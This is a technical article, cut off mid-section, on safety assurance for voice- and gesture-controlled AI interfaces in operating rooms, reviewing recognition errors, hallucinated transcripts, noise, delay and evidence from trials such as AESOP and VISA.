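# Safety assurance for AI-driven hands-free interfaces in operating rooms

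## What hands-free interfaces do in the operating room

A hands-free interface lets a person control equipment without touching it by hand, through voice, gesture, gaze, or head or foot movement. Operating rooms have long had simple ones, such as the foot switches surgeons use to work many instruments. In the 1990s, some surgeons steered the camera inside the patient by talking to AESOP, a voice-controlled robotic arm. Newer interfaces use machine-learning models to turn speech into text, classify hand movements from camera images and, in the latest designs, interpret a surgeon's ordinary sentences. These models make mistakes, and some of the equipment they control can injure a patient if it moves or switches on or off at the wrong moment. Safety assurance means finding out how such an interface fails, reducing the failures that matter, and giving other people good grounds to accept or reject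 the remaining risk.

### Why surgeons cannot simply reach for the controls

According to *Acoustic Biotopes, Listeners and Sound-Induced Action*, the surgeon and surgical assistants stay inside a sterile area for the whole operation, while circulating nurses and anaesthesiologists work outside it. People in the sterile area have "scrubbed", meaning they have disinfected their hands and put on a sterile gown and gloves. AORN's *Sterile Technique* (2024), a guideline summary from the American association of operating-room nurses, tells them to touch only sterile items, keep their hands above the waist and change gloves whenever they suspect contamination, including after touching the eyepieces of a surgical microscope. These rules are meant to prevent infection, as AORN warns that a break in sterility can carry microorganisms to the patient.

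Surgeons need to use computers during operations, above all to view the scans that guide the surgery, but keyboards, mice and touchscreens are not sterile. *Touchless Interaction in Surgery* describes how surgeons work around this. Most often, they ask somebody else to operate the computer. Some pull the gown over their hands and move the mouse with the cloth in between, so that only the unsterile back of the gown touches the unsterile mouse. This saves time but is risky, and it is poorly suited to invasive operations. Others take off their gloves, use the computer and scrub again, which can considerably delay a long procedure. A cover over the mouse makes it usable at the operating table until the cover tears.

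### The human relay

A hands-free interface would replace the practice of relaying commands through a colleague, so that practice is the fair standard of comparison, and it has well-known faults. For *A Qualitative Analysis of the Needs and Experiences of Hospital-based Clinicians*, Cronin, Kane and Doherty (2021) interviewed 35 hospital staff, most of them in Ireland, about their image archives. One junior doctor called it "such a pain" to direct a nurse to the exact slice of a scan. The nurse may not know the software or understand what the surgeon is looking for. Interviewees also described an unscrubbed colleague jiggling the mouse from time to time to stop the computer from logging everyone out.

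Noise makes relaying harder. Hughes, Manojlovich and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Hearing, and Communication in the Operating Room*, surveyed staff at an American teaching hospital, and 80% of the 225 who replied had difficulty hearing during operations. The most common remedy, reported by 58%, was asking for repetition. Some people do not ask, including a medical student whose method was to "stay quiet and hope I guessed right". Only 16% of the staff who received the survey answered it, and those who struggle to hear had more reason to answer, so the 80% may be too high for the whole workforce.

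Lingard, Espin and colleagues (2004) observed 48 operations for *Communication failures in the operating room* and judged 129 of 421 exchanges, about 30%, to be communication failures. The most common failure was poor timing, such as a surgeon asking about antibiotics an hour into the operation. Information was missing or inaccurate in 46 exchanges, 11% of the total, and only one of the 129 failures led to a visible procedural error. The 30% figure, the one most likely to appear in a sales presentation, does not measure how often nurses press the wrong button, so a manufacturer cannot meaningfully compare it with a 5% command error rate.

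*Gesture-Controlled Image Management for Operating Room* (Wipfli, Dubois-Ferrière and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of controlling image viewing. Thirty doctors and senior medical students completed standard image tasks with a mouse, with hand gestures and by instructing another person. They averaged 109 seconds with the mouse, 215 with gestures and 246 when instructing someone, so gestures took about 13% less time than instructing someone. Participants completed between 96% and 98% of tasks correctly in every condition, with no significant difference. The trial took place in a usability laboratory, and it counted a task as an error if the participant chose the wrong tool or took more than 30 seconds. Wipfli and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on controlling operating-room equipment in which voice control was slower than asking a person, although participants believed it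 was the fastest method, which suggests that user satisfaction is weak evidence of speed and even weaker evidence of safety.

Error rates also don't account for the check a human helper can provide. A nurse who hears an odd instruction can look at the patient and ask about it before acting. Nurses may not do this reliably, given what Hughes and colleagues heard about guessing, but an interface has no such check unless its designers build one in.

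### Inputs and equipment

Voice control leaves both hands free. It works best for distinct actions such as changing a mode, and less well for continuous adjustment, for which *Touchless Interaction in Surgery* favours gesture. Gesture interfaces track the hands or body with a camera or with motion sensors worn by the surgeon, and they need at least one free hand and some space around it. Gaze trackers infer where a person is looking. Head movements can steer a pointer, and feet can work pedals or a floor sensor. *Introducing a brain-computer interface to facilitate intraoperative medical imaging control* reports a feasibility study of control by brain signals.

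Designers often combine inputs. For example, a surgeon holding a catheter in one hand might point with the other and speak the command that places a marker on the image. Combined inputs can interfere with each other, as gaze and foot input did in an experiment cited in *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems*. Mentis, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) tried a system with both voice and gesture in chest surgery and concluded, in *Voice or Gesture in the Operating Room*, that neither was generally better for a given function. The better choice depended on the moment, which is a reason to offer both.

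Hands-free interfaces control equipment ranging from screens to machines that act on the body. Image viewers are the most studied. Designers have also connected the interfaces to surgical lights, endoscope cameras, operating tables and insufflators, which pump gas into the abdomen to make room for instruments. The same kind of recognition error can therefore turn a page on a screen or tilt a patient, depending on the equipment being controlled.

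### One request through the command chain

The command chain is the series of steps from a person's input to a device's action: activation, recognition, interpretation, execution and feedback. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026) uses a surgeon's request to "make the light brighter and then switch to the endoscope view" to explain SurgicalRoomAgent, a laboratory prototype from a Chinese equipment company. The prototype's design shows where AI enters the chain.

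A wake word activates the voice system and signals that a command follows. A small model checks incoming sound for that word and opens the channel when the match is close enough. In the recognition step, a second model transcribes the speech, and a correction program replaces misheard words with similar-sounding medical terms. Because people in the room keep talking after the wake word, a language model reads the transcript along with the last few exchanges and labels it as a command or chatter, and the system passes on only the commands.

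A larger language model interprets the request. It receives the transcript and the current state of the connected devices, and it writes a list of tasks in a format that other software can read. Here the list has two entries, one for the lamp and one for the video source. "Brighter" doesn't specify a number, so the model or the lamp's software has to supply one. The surgeon also said "and then", but Zhou's planner finds no dependency between the tasks and runs them at the same time. The order doesn't matter for a lamp and a monitor, but it might be essential for two movements of an operating table.

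Conventional software can execute the tasks without AI. It sends each task to the right device and keeps values such as brightness within the device's limits. For feedback, a speech synthesiser reads out a reply, and the team can also see the lamp change. Zhou's prototype starts the devices as soon as the task list is complete, while the language model is still generating the reply, so the surgeon may hear the reply after the devices have already acted.

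Other hands-free inputs go through the same steps. In a gesture interface, an unusual pose can replace the wake word, and a movement classifier replaces the transcriber.

### Fixed vocabulary and free speech

Older voice systems accept a fixed list of phrases, each of which triggers one action. Anything else should trigger no action, and a tester can try every phrase on the list. However, the surgeon has to remember the exact words. Such systems also coped poorly with complex tasks, which is why *Use of Commercial Off-The-Shelf Devices for the Detection of Manual Gestures* calls AESOP and its contemporary HERMES impractical.

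A language model lets a surgeon phrase the same request in many ways. Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a system called VISA, described in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, that treats "show from the front" and "show the anterior view" as one request, corrects a misheard "city" to "CT", and uses earlier commands to interpret "zoom in" when a surgeon says nothing more. The set of possible actions can still be small and fixed, as in VISA, where the model picks from a short menu for each type of data. But the set of sentences that can lead to each action is open-ended, so no tester can try them all.

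Software that can interpret a garbled phrase as a valid command can also misinterpret words that meant something else as a valid command, whereas a system with a fixed vocabulary would more often do nothing. The more flexible software is also less repeatable. Zhou runs the planning model at a temperature of 0.7, a randomness setting at which the same sentence can produce different output.

### Names for the errors

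A false activation occurs when the system acts, or starts listening for a command, when nobody has addressed it. In a false rejection, the system ignores an input meant for it. This can happen because it misses the wake word, transcribes the command incorrectly or filters the command out as chatter. In a substitution, the system carries out a valid command other than the one given, which includes performing the right action on the wrong device. In VISA, for example, "zoom in" could lead to a substitution because it could apply to either a CT scan or a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy.

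Users also make errors. A use error is a user action or omission that produces a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. For example, a surgeon might say "up" thinking the lamp is selected, and raise the table instead. A display that hides the selection can contribute to this error.

### Commands, advice and autonomy

Discussions of AI in surgery often conflate three kinds of product. A hands-free interface carries out a decision that the surgeon has already made. VISA, for example, puts patient data on the surgeon's video and does not move the surgical robot. Advisory software offers information or a recommendation and leaves the action to people. Zhou mentions one example, GePpeTto, a chatbot that answers questions about surgery and controls no devices. An autonomous robot chooses and performs movements without a command for each one, such as moving the camera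 to follow the instruments.

Robotic assistants with some autonomy are mostly still in the laboratory. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of them, about 70% of which dealt with guiding the endoscope. Researchers tested the robots on physical models, in simulation or on tissue outside the body.

Interfaces, advisory systems and autonomous devices need different safety evidence. An interface has to do what the surgeon asked, but it can do so perfectly even when the request is a bad one. Advice has to be correct, and its users have to be able to tell when it is not. An autonomous movement has to suit the patient at that moment, and there is no request to check it against. The same product can fall into more than one category. A camera arm that moves left on a spoken order is an interface, but it becomes autonomous when it follows the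 instruments unprompted. Zhou's plans for SurgicalRoomAgent include recognising the phase of the operation from video and adjusting devices automatically. Those adjustments would be autonomous, so evidence about how well the system obeys commands would not cover them.

### Who is involved, and what they have to show

The manufacturer designs the interface and writes its intended use, which states what the product is for, who uses it and where. Other companies may supply much of the AI. VISA runs on Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and Gemma, a language model from Google, and Park and colleagues had to add correction rules because Whisper did not know medical vocabulary. Such suppliers may never have considered use in an operating room. The hospital buys the interface, connects it to lamps, tables and archives from other companies, and trains the staff. The surgeon gives the commands,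 while the rest of the theatre team works within reach of the moving equipment and talks within range of the same microphone. A regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell the product and on what evidence. The patient bears the physical harm and, under general anaesthesia, cannot notice or object to a wrong movement.

These parties need a common measure, and an error rate alone is not enough, because risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A viewer that opens the wrong scan once in fifty requests may be tolerable if the surgeon sees the mistake and asks again, but dangerous if the wrong scan looks like the right one. An operating table that tilts the wrong way equally often is unacceptable in almost any operation.

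A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a voice-controlled surgical lamp, it would have to show how often the lamp does something nobody asked for, how that can affect a patient during surgery, and whether a nurse moving the lamp on request in the same noisy room would do better.

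## How spoken commands go wrong

A spoken command can fail at any step of the command chain, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. If the system ignores a command, nothing happens and the surgeon can repeat it. If it carries out a different command, someone has to notice the change. A lamp that goes dark is obvious, but a CT image from two centimetres above the requested level can look normal.

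### Early systems with a fixed vocabulary

AESOP, the voice-controlled camera arm of the 1990s, responded to a few words such as "up", "back" and "left". *Laparoscopic visual field Voice vs foot pedal interfaces for control* (Allaf, Jackman and colleagues, 1998) compared voice control with the arm's standard foot pedal in a laboratory model. The pedal was faster and caused fewer interface failures. Voice control was more accurate and let surgeons keep their eyes on the operation, though it may have demanded more of their attention. Users stopped improving with the pedal by the third trial but were still improving slightly with voice, so lack of practice may explain part of the gap.

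Human assistants also compared well with AESOP in a randomised study by Kraft, Jäger and colleagues (2004), *The AESOP robot system in laparoscopic surgery*. The study had two groups of 120 patients, one with gallstones and the other with a hernia. Operations with the robot took significantly longer to prepare and perform. Human assistants needed fewer commands and fewer manual corrections to the camera, and surgeons preferred working with them. The robot's main benefit was saving a member of staff.

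In Japan, surgeons who had trouble with misrecognition used altered English pronunciation to re-record AESOP's voice cards, which hold samples of each command. Misrecognition of "left" fell from 25.1% to 13.1%, and of the wake word "AESOP" from 17.5% to 9.2%, while "in" and "right" barely changed. These rates don't show how often the arm stood still and how often it moved the wrong way.

Later products connected voice control to more of the room. *Integrated operation systems and voice recognition in minimally invasive surgery* (Perrakis, Hohenberger and Horbach, 2013) compared Siemens's SIOS with Karl Storz's OR1. After training, 74 people from five countries used the systems to adjust the operating table, increase gas pressure, switch on the video recorder and control the endoscope's light source. Surgeons repeated an average of 2.4 commands with SIOS and 14.7 with OR1, and only OR1 made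 functional errors. Because two commercial systems performed so differently on the same tasks, a manufacturer can't rely on another product's results to support its own safety case.

A more recent comparison also found slightly better results with a human camera operator. In *Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System for the da Vinci* (2024), twenty people, nineteen of them with no surgical experience, used a surgical robot to push wires into marked holes. They directed the camera with spoken keywords or by asking a human operator, who was told to do only what they asked. Participants averaged 7.71 correct insertions with the human and 6.96 with the automated camera, although 13 of the 20 preferred the automated version. The automated camera also followed the instruments by itself, so its tracking may account for some of the difference.

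### VISA: design and overall results

Park and colleagues built the voice agent VISA to display patient data during robotic surgery. It does not move instruments, although Zhou describes it as controlling functions of the da Vinci surgical robot. VISA shows how errors pass through a system based on language models.

A speech detector called Silero picks out voices, and a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes them and searches the text for the wake word "davinci". The system then records until it detects four seconds of silence and sends the recording to a server, where a larger version of Whisper transcribes the command. The language model Gemma corrects the transcript and checks whether the command is valid. If the command is invalid, the system goes back to listening; otherwise, Gemma passes it to one of three programs, which display clinical facts, CT scans and three-dimensional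 models of the anatomy. That program uses Gemma again to choose an action from its menu and fill in details, such as how far to move through a scan. The designers set Gemma's randomness to zero to make its output repeatable.

Park and colleagues tested VISA outside live surgery, using 240 commands and data from one lung-surgery patient. Of the commands, 225 asked for one action and 15 combined several. A third named both the action and its object, a third left one out, as in "zoom in", and a third were conversational questions.

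The system handled 158 commands (65.8%) correctly at every stage. It produced the correct final result at the first attempt for 214 (89.2%), because later stages repaired earlier mistakes. When the speaker could try again after up to three rejections, the figure rose to 230 (95.8%). This last figure counts a command as successful even if a surgeon has to say "show the CT views" four times. A buyer should ask which of the three measures a sales brochure uses.

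All three figures leave out the wake word, which Park and colleagues tested separately. VISA recognised it in 266 of 300 attempts, or 88.7%. If the wake-word and command results both hold in use, about 79% of requests, including the wake word, would succeed at the first attempt.

Of the ten commands that still failed after retries, VISA kept rejecting three short ones whose meaning depended on context. For at least three others, it displayed something plausible but wrong. When a surgeon asked, "Could you reduce coronal image?", meaning to shrink the picture, VISA moved to a different slice of the scan. The surgeon would notice a rejection but might not notice the changed slice.

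### The wake word

The 34 missed wake words were false rejections, and VISA transcribed some of them as "David" or "dubbing". Surgeons can usually see that a display has not changed. They may not notice a missed command to a device outside their view, such as a video recorder, until someone looks for the recording.

False activations are harder to study because they depend on everything else people say. Park and colleagues ran the wake-word detector for an hour while someone spoke an unrelated sentence, such as "apply suction", every four minutes. None of the 15 sentences activated the system, but a surgical team says far more than that in an hour, and 15 sentences are too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false activations. None of the sentences contained the wake word, "Davinci", which staff have good reason to say to each other because it is also the name of the robot they are using.

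When a system is activated by mistake, it starts listening without any visible change and may treat the next sentence anyone speaks as a command. Designers can add a tone to signal that the system is listening. In the virtual-reality trial in *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems*, surgeons found this activation tone more useful than the tone that confirmed a completed command, because they could usually see the light change. The exceptions were saving and loading a light setting. A setting saved in the wrong slot has no visible effect until someone loads it.

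Errors can also begin before wake-word recognition, in the software that detects when somebody is speaking. *SigmaCollab* (2025) tested a voice assistant that used the same speech detector as VISA. Missed speech and falsely detected speech together equaled 12.4% of total speaking time. A detector that cuts off the start of a sentence can remove the wake word or the first word of the command.

### Noise, overlapping speech and masks

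Scherl, Männle and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented reality during parotid surgery*, measured how noise affected the HoloLens 1, an older headset that displayed a patient's tumour and nearby structures on command. In a soundproof booth, they played recorded commands at a constant 65 decibels. The headset recognised all of them in silence, but fewer than 40% once operating-room noise rose above 60 decibels. The median noise level in their operating room was 56.9 decibels. The mixture of sounds also mattered, since the headset still recognised about 90% of commands against loud suction noise alone.

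During real operations, a voice-control system recognised 15 of 40 spoken commands, compared with 2 of 40 in a booth at similar noise levels. Speakers in the operating room had raised their voices without realising it. A test that plays commands at a fixed volume can therefore underestimate performance, although 15 of 40 is still far too low for practical use.

Newer speech recognisers handle steady noise better but still struggle when people talk over each other. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested speech recognition for cancer team meetings, using 1,270 altered recordings. Word errors stayed low in recordings with mainly background noise, while the recordings with the most errors combined overlapping speech with echo and altered speaking speed. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for everyday memory support, identifies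 overlapping speech in an echoing room as the more dangerous condition because the transcript is fluent but wrong. In a system that accepts free speech, such a transcript is more likely than gibberish to be accepted as a command.

Testing with simulated noise can understate a speech recogniser's error rate. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a Chinese recogniser on synthetic speech made from endoscopy reports (*Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming*, 2026). It got 3.29% of characters wrong on synthetic speech with simulated endoscopy-room noise, but 14.14% on 600 real recordings from six doctors. The recordings contained dictation, so these figures are not command error rates, but they suggest that manufacturers should test with speech recorded in real procedure rooms.

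Surgical masks seem to matter less than noise, at least for human listeners. In *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise*, Toscano and Toscano (2021) found that a surgical mask made no significant difference to how well people understood sentences, even in loud babble, though some other masks reduced accuracy by up to 18.2% in that noise. The six surgeons in the virtual-reality lighting trial wore medical masks, and the researchers did not see recognition suffer. But the group was small, and software may handle muffled speech differently from people, so a manufacturer still needs to test with the masks its users wear.

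### Accents and individual voices

One surgeon in the lighting trial had so much trouble with the English speech commands that they used only gestures in the final round. *PAREDA* (2026) tested a very small version of Whisper on accented English from discussions among language-technology researchers. The model's average error rate was 45.8% for technical terms and 7.6% for common grammatical words. Operating-room commands also rely on technical terms, so an overall word error rate can understate how often the most important words are misrecognized.

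Yang and colleagues found that error rates differed widely between doctors in the same hospital. Before special training, their recogniser got about 16% of characters wrong for one doctor and 25% for another. Training reduced these rates to about 10% and 19%, which left one doctor with almost twice the other's error rate, a difference that an average across users would conceal.

Scherl and colleagues found that the headset recognised 67% of commands in male voices and 61% in female voices when both were played at the same volume in the booth. During surgery, when speakers chose their own volume, it recognised 8 of 20 commands from men and 7 of 20 from women. Twenty commands per group are too few to show that the difference had disappeared.

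For VISA, Park and colleagues compared human speech with four synthetic voices, two male and two female, chosen for clear, native-sounding pronunciation. The system transcribed the synthetic voices more accurately, but human speech had the highest success rate after retries, because people restated rejected commands more clearly and stressed the important words. Testing with synthetic speech can therefore overstate how accurate transcription will be in use, and it doesn't show how people recover from errors. Because all four synthetic voices sounded native, they also provide little evidence about how well the system handles accents.

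When a system recognizes a surgeon's voice poorly, it usually rejects their commands repeatedly, so the surgeon is likely to notice. The rest of the team may think the surgeon is bad at using the system. A hospital that logs only completed commands would have no record of these rejections.

### Similar words, numbers and negation

Most of VISA's transcription errors replaced medical terms with common words that sound alike, such as "city" for "CT", "corona" for "coronal" and "long" for "lung". The program for CT scans had the lowest transcription accuracy because it depended on the term "CT". Ordinary words were also transcribed wrongly, such as "zoom" as "June". In a system with a fixed vocabulary, "June" would match no command.

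The danger is greater when one valid command resembles another. *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) describes a system with seven commands for a robotic arm that holds tissue, including "pull more" and "pull less". The software counts how many words differ between the transcript and each command, divides that by the number of words in the command, and selects the closest match below a set limit. If the transcript contains only "pull", it lacks one of the two words in each of these commands, so both have an error of 50%. If the limit is above 50%, the software would then select one of two opposite movements without any evidence for either. Choosing commands that share no words would remove this problem.

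Both the recogniser and the user can get a number wrong. VISA accepts commands such as "sagittal minus 30", which moves 30 steps through a scan. If the recogniser gets the number wrong, VISA shows a real image of the same patient that doesn't look faulty. On the user's side, one surgeon in the lighting trial found it hard to estimate the measurements that spoken commands required, and two participants in the later laboratory trial suggested replacing percentages with a scale of 1 to 10.

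Losing a single negative word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated medical consultations and used a language model to turn the transcripts into clinical notes. In their examples, a patient's "don't" disappeared, two "hours" became two "days", and "flights of stairs" became "steps". Mild background noise increased the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but nearly doubled the proportion of unsafe notes from 13.6%. With other people's voices in the background, about two-thirds of the notes were unsafe even at the lowest level tested.

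Another language model rated the notes, and writing a note differs from controlling a device, but the same mechanism applies to commands. If "don't raise the table" loses its first word, the remaining words are still a valid instruction, and the team would notice the error only when the table moved.

### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers based on large neural networks sometimes produce words with no basis in the audio, an error researchers call hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Another study found hallucinations in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of speech, more often in recordings with long pauses. Surgical teams also go quiet for long stretches while equipment hums and beeps, so a recogniser that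 runs continuously would have many opportunities to make this error.

Recognisers other than Whisper also invent text, and not only during silence. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts from seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper, against recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. The researchers had selected difficult recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

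When the seven recognisers invented text, each tended to produce a small set of phrases, and the most common across all seven included "okay", "yeah" and "yes". These are also natural answers to a read-back, in which the system states the command it recognised and waits for a person to accept or cancel it. A recogniser that invents "yes" while the surgeon is still thinking could confirm a command that nobody approved. The team would hear the read-back and then see the device act, and each person might assume that someone else had answered.

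Invented text is hard to detect automatically. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the invented passages, and only 53.9% of the passages it flagged were actually invented. Invented text also appears in transcripts of surgical speech, and the method in *Automating Feedback Analysis in Surgical Training* (2024) includes a separate step to remove it.

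### Talk meant for someone else, and the wrong speaker

A surgeon who has just activated the system may then speak to a nurse. Park and colleagues tested this case by following the wake word with the same 15 unrelated sentences. VISA correctly rejected 12 but treated three as requests for patient information. These were questions about the patient's vital signs, the carbon dioxide pressure and the time since the team sent a tissue sample for analysis. VISA had none of this information, so it either showed the previous display again or hid it. A surgeon who asks for the carbon dioxide pressure and sees a number from an earlier request could mistake it for the answer.

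If only some people may control a device, the system also needs to identify who is speaking, which is difficult in a noisy room. *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (2026) had to correct by hand the labels showing who spoke when in operating-room recordings. Background voices can also add content to a transcript. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a patient described an ankle ache, and the noisy transcript added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin".

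*A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration using speech recognition* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks both what is said and who says it during the safety checklist. If a nurse confirms something that the surgeon should confirm, the system marks the item as uncertain and asks for a new check. In simulated operating rooms, the system had an equal error rate of about 3.1%, which is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. These results call for caution because the paper describes its speech recogniser as one type of network in the abstract and another in the methods, and several of its references don't match the claims they are cited for.

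A voice interface may accept sound from a source that isn't authorized to give commands. Unless the system announces whose voice it has accepted, the team may not know where a command came from.

### What language models repair and what they get wrong

Language models account for much of the difference between VISA's 65.8% and 89.2%. The rules for correcting misheard medical terms work because users have no reason to say a word like "city" to a scan viewer, so it can be treated as a mishearing. The model can also interpret commands that its designers did not list. It interpreted "move front front" as a movement of 30 units and calculated the position of the middle slice when a user asked for it.

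When someone asked for "age info", Whisper transcribed it as "age in full" and Gemma changed this to "age information in full", but a later step still correctly displayed only the patient's age. VISA got other requests wrong. It responded to "Can you view the superior angle?" by rotating the model upwards instead of showing it from above, and to "pre-existing condition" by displaying the diagnosis as well as the patient's other illnesses. These errors are harder to notice than a rejection because the display changed in a way that loosely fitted the request.

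Using a language model to correct transcripts can damage text that was already right. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes an experiment on Mandarin speech in which a recogniser had a character error rate of 5.06%. When a language model corrected the transcripts without any checks, the rate rose to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. The researchers then made the model identify faulty transcripts first, divide the work into smaller tasks, repeat its corrections and verify the answer. This reduced the error rate to 4.69%, slightly better than with no correction. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) adds that an average word error rate hides this damage when the model works without the audio. VISA's correction step also works only from text, so it can't check a doubtful word against the recording.

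Context can also cause errors. VISA resolves an ambiguous "zoom in" using a record of the last three corrected commands and the program that handled each one. That record may not match what the surgeon is looking at now. If the surgeon's last request concerned the CT scan but the surgeon has since turned to the model, "zoom in" may enlarge the wrong picture. An earlier false activation can cause the same problem by adding to the record a command that nobody gave. On VISA's display, the surgeon would probably see the mistake and lose a few seconds. If a system used the same method to decide whether "up" meant the lamp or the operating table, a mistake could move the patient.

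When a section of video contains no command, VISA's correction step changes the empty input to a request to select the program used last, which restores the previous display. This is reasonable when only a picture is affected, but a designer of equipment that moves would need to make sure that it never acts without input.

Composite commands, which request several actions, were the most difficult. After retries, 3 of the 15 failed, compared with 7 of the 225 single commands. VISA could handle "view from the front and rotate left" because one action in its menu covered both parts, but it had trouble with "zoom in and rotate to the left", which needed two actions in sequence. A system that completes only half of such a request leaves the device in a state the surgeon did not ask for, and the surgeon has to work out which half is missing.

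### Delay

A correct command can still cause trouble if the system acts on it late. VISA took an average of 1.97 seconds to recognise its wake word, and it waits for four seconds of silence before processing a command. It then runs several language-model steps in sequence, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the combined delay is a problem when time matters. In a busy operating room, it may also take a while to get four seconds of silence.

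Simpler systems respond faster. Davila and colleagues measured an average delay of about 1.7 seconds between the end of a command and the start of the robot's movement, and 1.29 seconds for "stop". *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems*, a review of controls for robotic camera holders, gives two seconds as typical for a voice-controlled task and notes that surgeons dislike the longer delays caused by repeating commands.

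Delay also causes use errors, because a slow response looks the same as a missed command. The surgeon may repeat the request just before the device carries out the first one. Repeating "raise the table" may raise it twice as far, although repeating a command with a fixed target, such as "set brightness to 60%", does no harm.

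## How gesture, gaze, foot and combined input go wrong

While operating, surgeons can stop talking but still have to move their hands, look around and shift their weight. An interface that takes commands from movement has to distinguish those commands from this ordinary movement. Designers usually require a deliberate extra action, such as holding a pose or tapping twice, which works like a wake word. A more distinctive action causes fewer false activations, but it takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

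### Telling a gesture from surgery

Most gesture interfaces use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. Software finds the hand or body in the image, and a classifier compares its pose or path with a set of known gestures. In the lighting system in *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems*, a surgeon makes an "OK" sign to move the beam or a fist to change the brightness, and holds it for 1.5 seconds. A tone then signals that the system is tracking the hand. This delay filters out brief movements, but surgeons grip instruments for much longer than 1.5 seconds, and a gripping hand can look like a fist.

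Tracking also has to stop reliably. The light follows the surgeon's hand until the hand opens. One surgeon who tried the system in virtual reality was unsure how to end the tracking, and a participant in the later laboratory trial wanted a spoken command to switch it off. If tracking continues when the surgeon goes back to operating, the light moves with the surgeon's hand.

Posture can help separate commands from other movements. A surgeon facing the screen is more likely to be addressing it than one bent over the patient, although a surgeon may also face the screen to point out a tumour to a trainee. *Use of Commercial Off-The-Shelf Devices for the Detection of Manual Gestures* reports an experiment in which the false-positive rate fell from 20.76% to 2.33% when software combined hand movements with cues such as the user's focus of attention.

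In the same experiment, tracking sometimes failed when several people were in view, which is normal at an operating table. The lighting researchers trained their software to follow only blue gloves to avoid this problem. Blood on the gloves can make this method fail. It also limits control to whoever wears blue, which may not suit the team. During an 81-minute liver operation they observed, the lead surgeon made only about 20% of the 21 light adjustments, and three assistants made the rest.

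Camera-based control has other limits. Participants wanted to move the light to places outside the camera's range. Wipfli and colleagues cite a trial in which infrared radiation from overhead lights may have disturbed the depth sensor. If an assistant leans into the camera's view before a gesture, this causes a false rejection, and if the assistant leans in halfway through, the light may stop in the wrong place.

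Motion sensors worn on the body don't need good lighting or a clear view. *Artificial intelligence in interventional radiology* (Glielmo, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) cites a system with sensors on the head and body that recognised 90% of gestures. The other 10% were missed or misread, and worn sensors generally need training on recorded movements before use.

### Gesture trials

The crossover trial by Wipfli and colleagues shows how well gestures can work when users' hands are otherwise free. Its 30 participants were 13 medical students, 14 residents and three senior doctors. Each completed nine scenarios with X-rays and CT scans, three using gestures, three using a mouse and three by instructing another person, in an order that varied between groups. Gestures were slower than the mouse but slightly faster than instructing another person, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

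Participants learned the gestures quickly. After a demonstration and two minutes of free practice, they completed 84% of tasks correctly in the first learning scenario and 96% in the second. The test tasks were so easy that most scores were close to the maximum, which would hide a modest difference between methods.

The trial provides little evidence about false activations. Participants were not operating, so they made no surgical movements that the software could mistake for commands. Wipfli and colleagues also excluded switching gesture control on and off from the score, although that step separates commands from other movements.

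The lighting study has a similar gap, because the researchers saw recognition errors with both speech and gesture but did not report how many. Six surgeons used the virtual-reality version. The laboratory group, made up of eleven surgeons or surgical assistants and one medical student, used real ceiling lights. They aimed the light at two marks, set a different brightness for each, saved both settings and switched between them. Nine of the twelve could imagine using the system regularly. Four participants found positioning by gesture slow because the motors lagged behind the hand, which makes it easy to overshoot.

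### Surgeons do not share a natural set of gestures

Surgeons choose different gestures for the same command, even though designers often call gestures intuitive. Madapana, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *Gestures for Picture Archiving and Communication Systems (PACS) operation*, asked nine neurosurgeons to invent gestures for 34 image-viewer commands. The surgeons then used their own gestures while a hidden researcher operated the viewer, so recognition software could not influence the results.

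The nine surgeons barely agreed on whole gestures. Their average score on a standard measure of agreement was 0.13, where 1 means that everyone chose the same gesture and the minimum for nine people is one ninth, or 0.11. Madapana and colleagues then described each gesture by features such as direction and number of extended fingers, and measured how many features each pair of gestures shared, which gave a score of 0.29. They interpret the higher score as evidence of greater agreement, but the two scores use different scales, so the change of measure may explain much of the increase. The individual features are more useful to a designer. For example, about 70% of the surgeons used an outward movement to zoom in and an inward one to zoom out.

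Any standard set will therefore include gestures that many surgeons would not have chosen and so must memorise. Madapana and colleagues reduced the number of gestures by reusing movements, so that "left" can shift an image or switch to another panel, depending on the gesture before it. If the system misreads the earlier gesture, or the surgeon forgets making it, "left" triggers a command the surgeon did not intend (a substitution).

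The lighting system has a riskier pair of gestures. A surgeon moves a "peace" sign forwards to save a light setting and backwards to load one, then left or right to choose the slot. A surgeon who confuses forwards with backwards could overwrite the setting they wanted to restore. Four of the twelve laboratory participants found this gesture unintuitive and too complex.

### Feedback when there is nothing to touch

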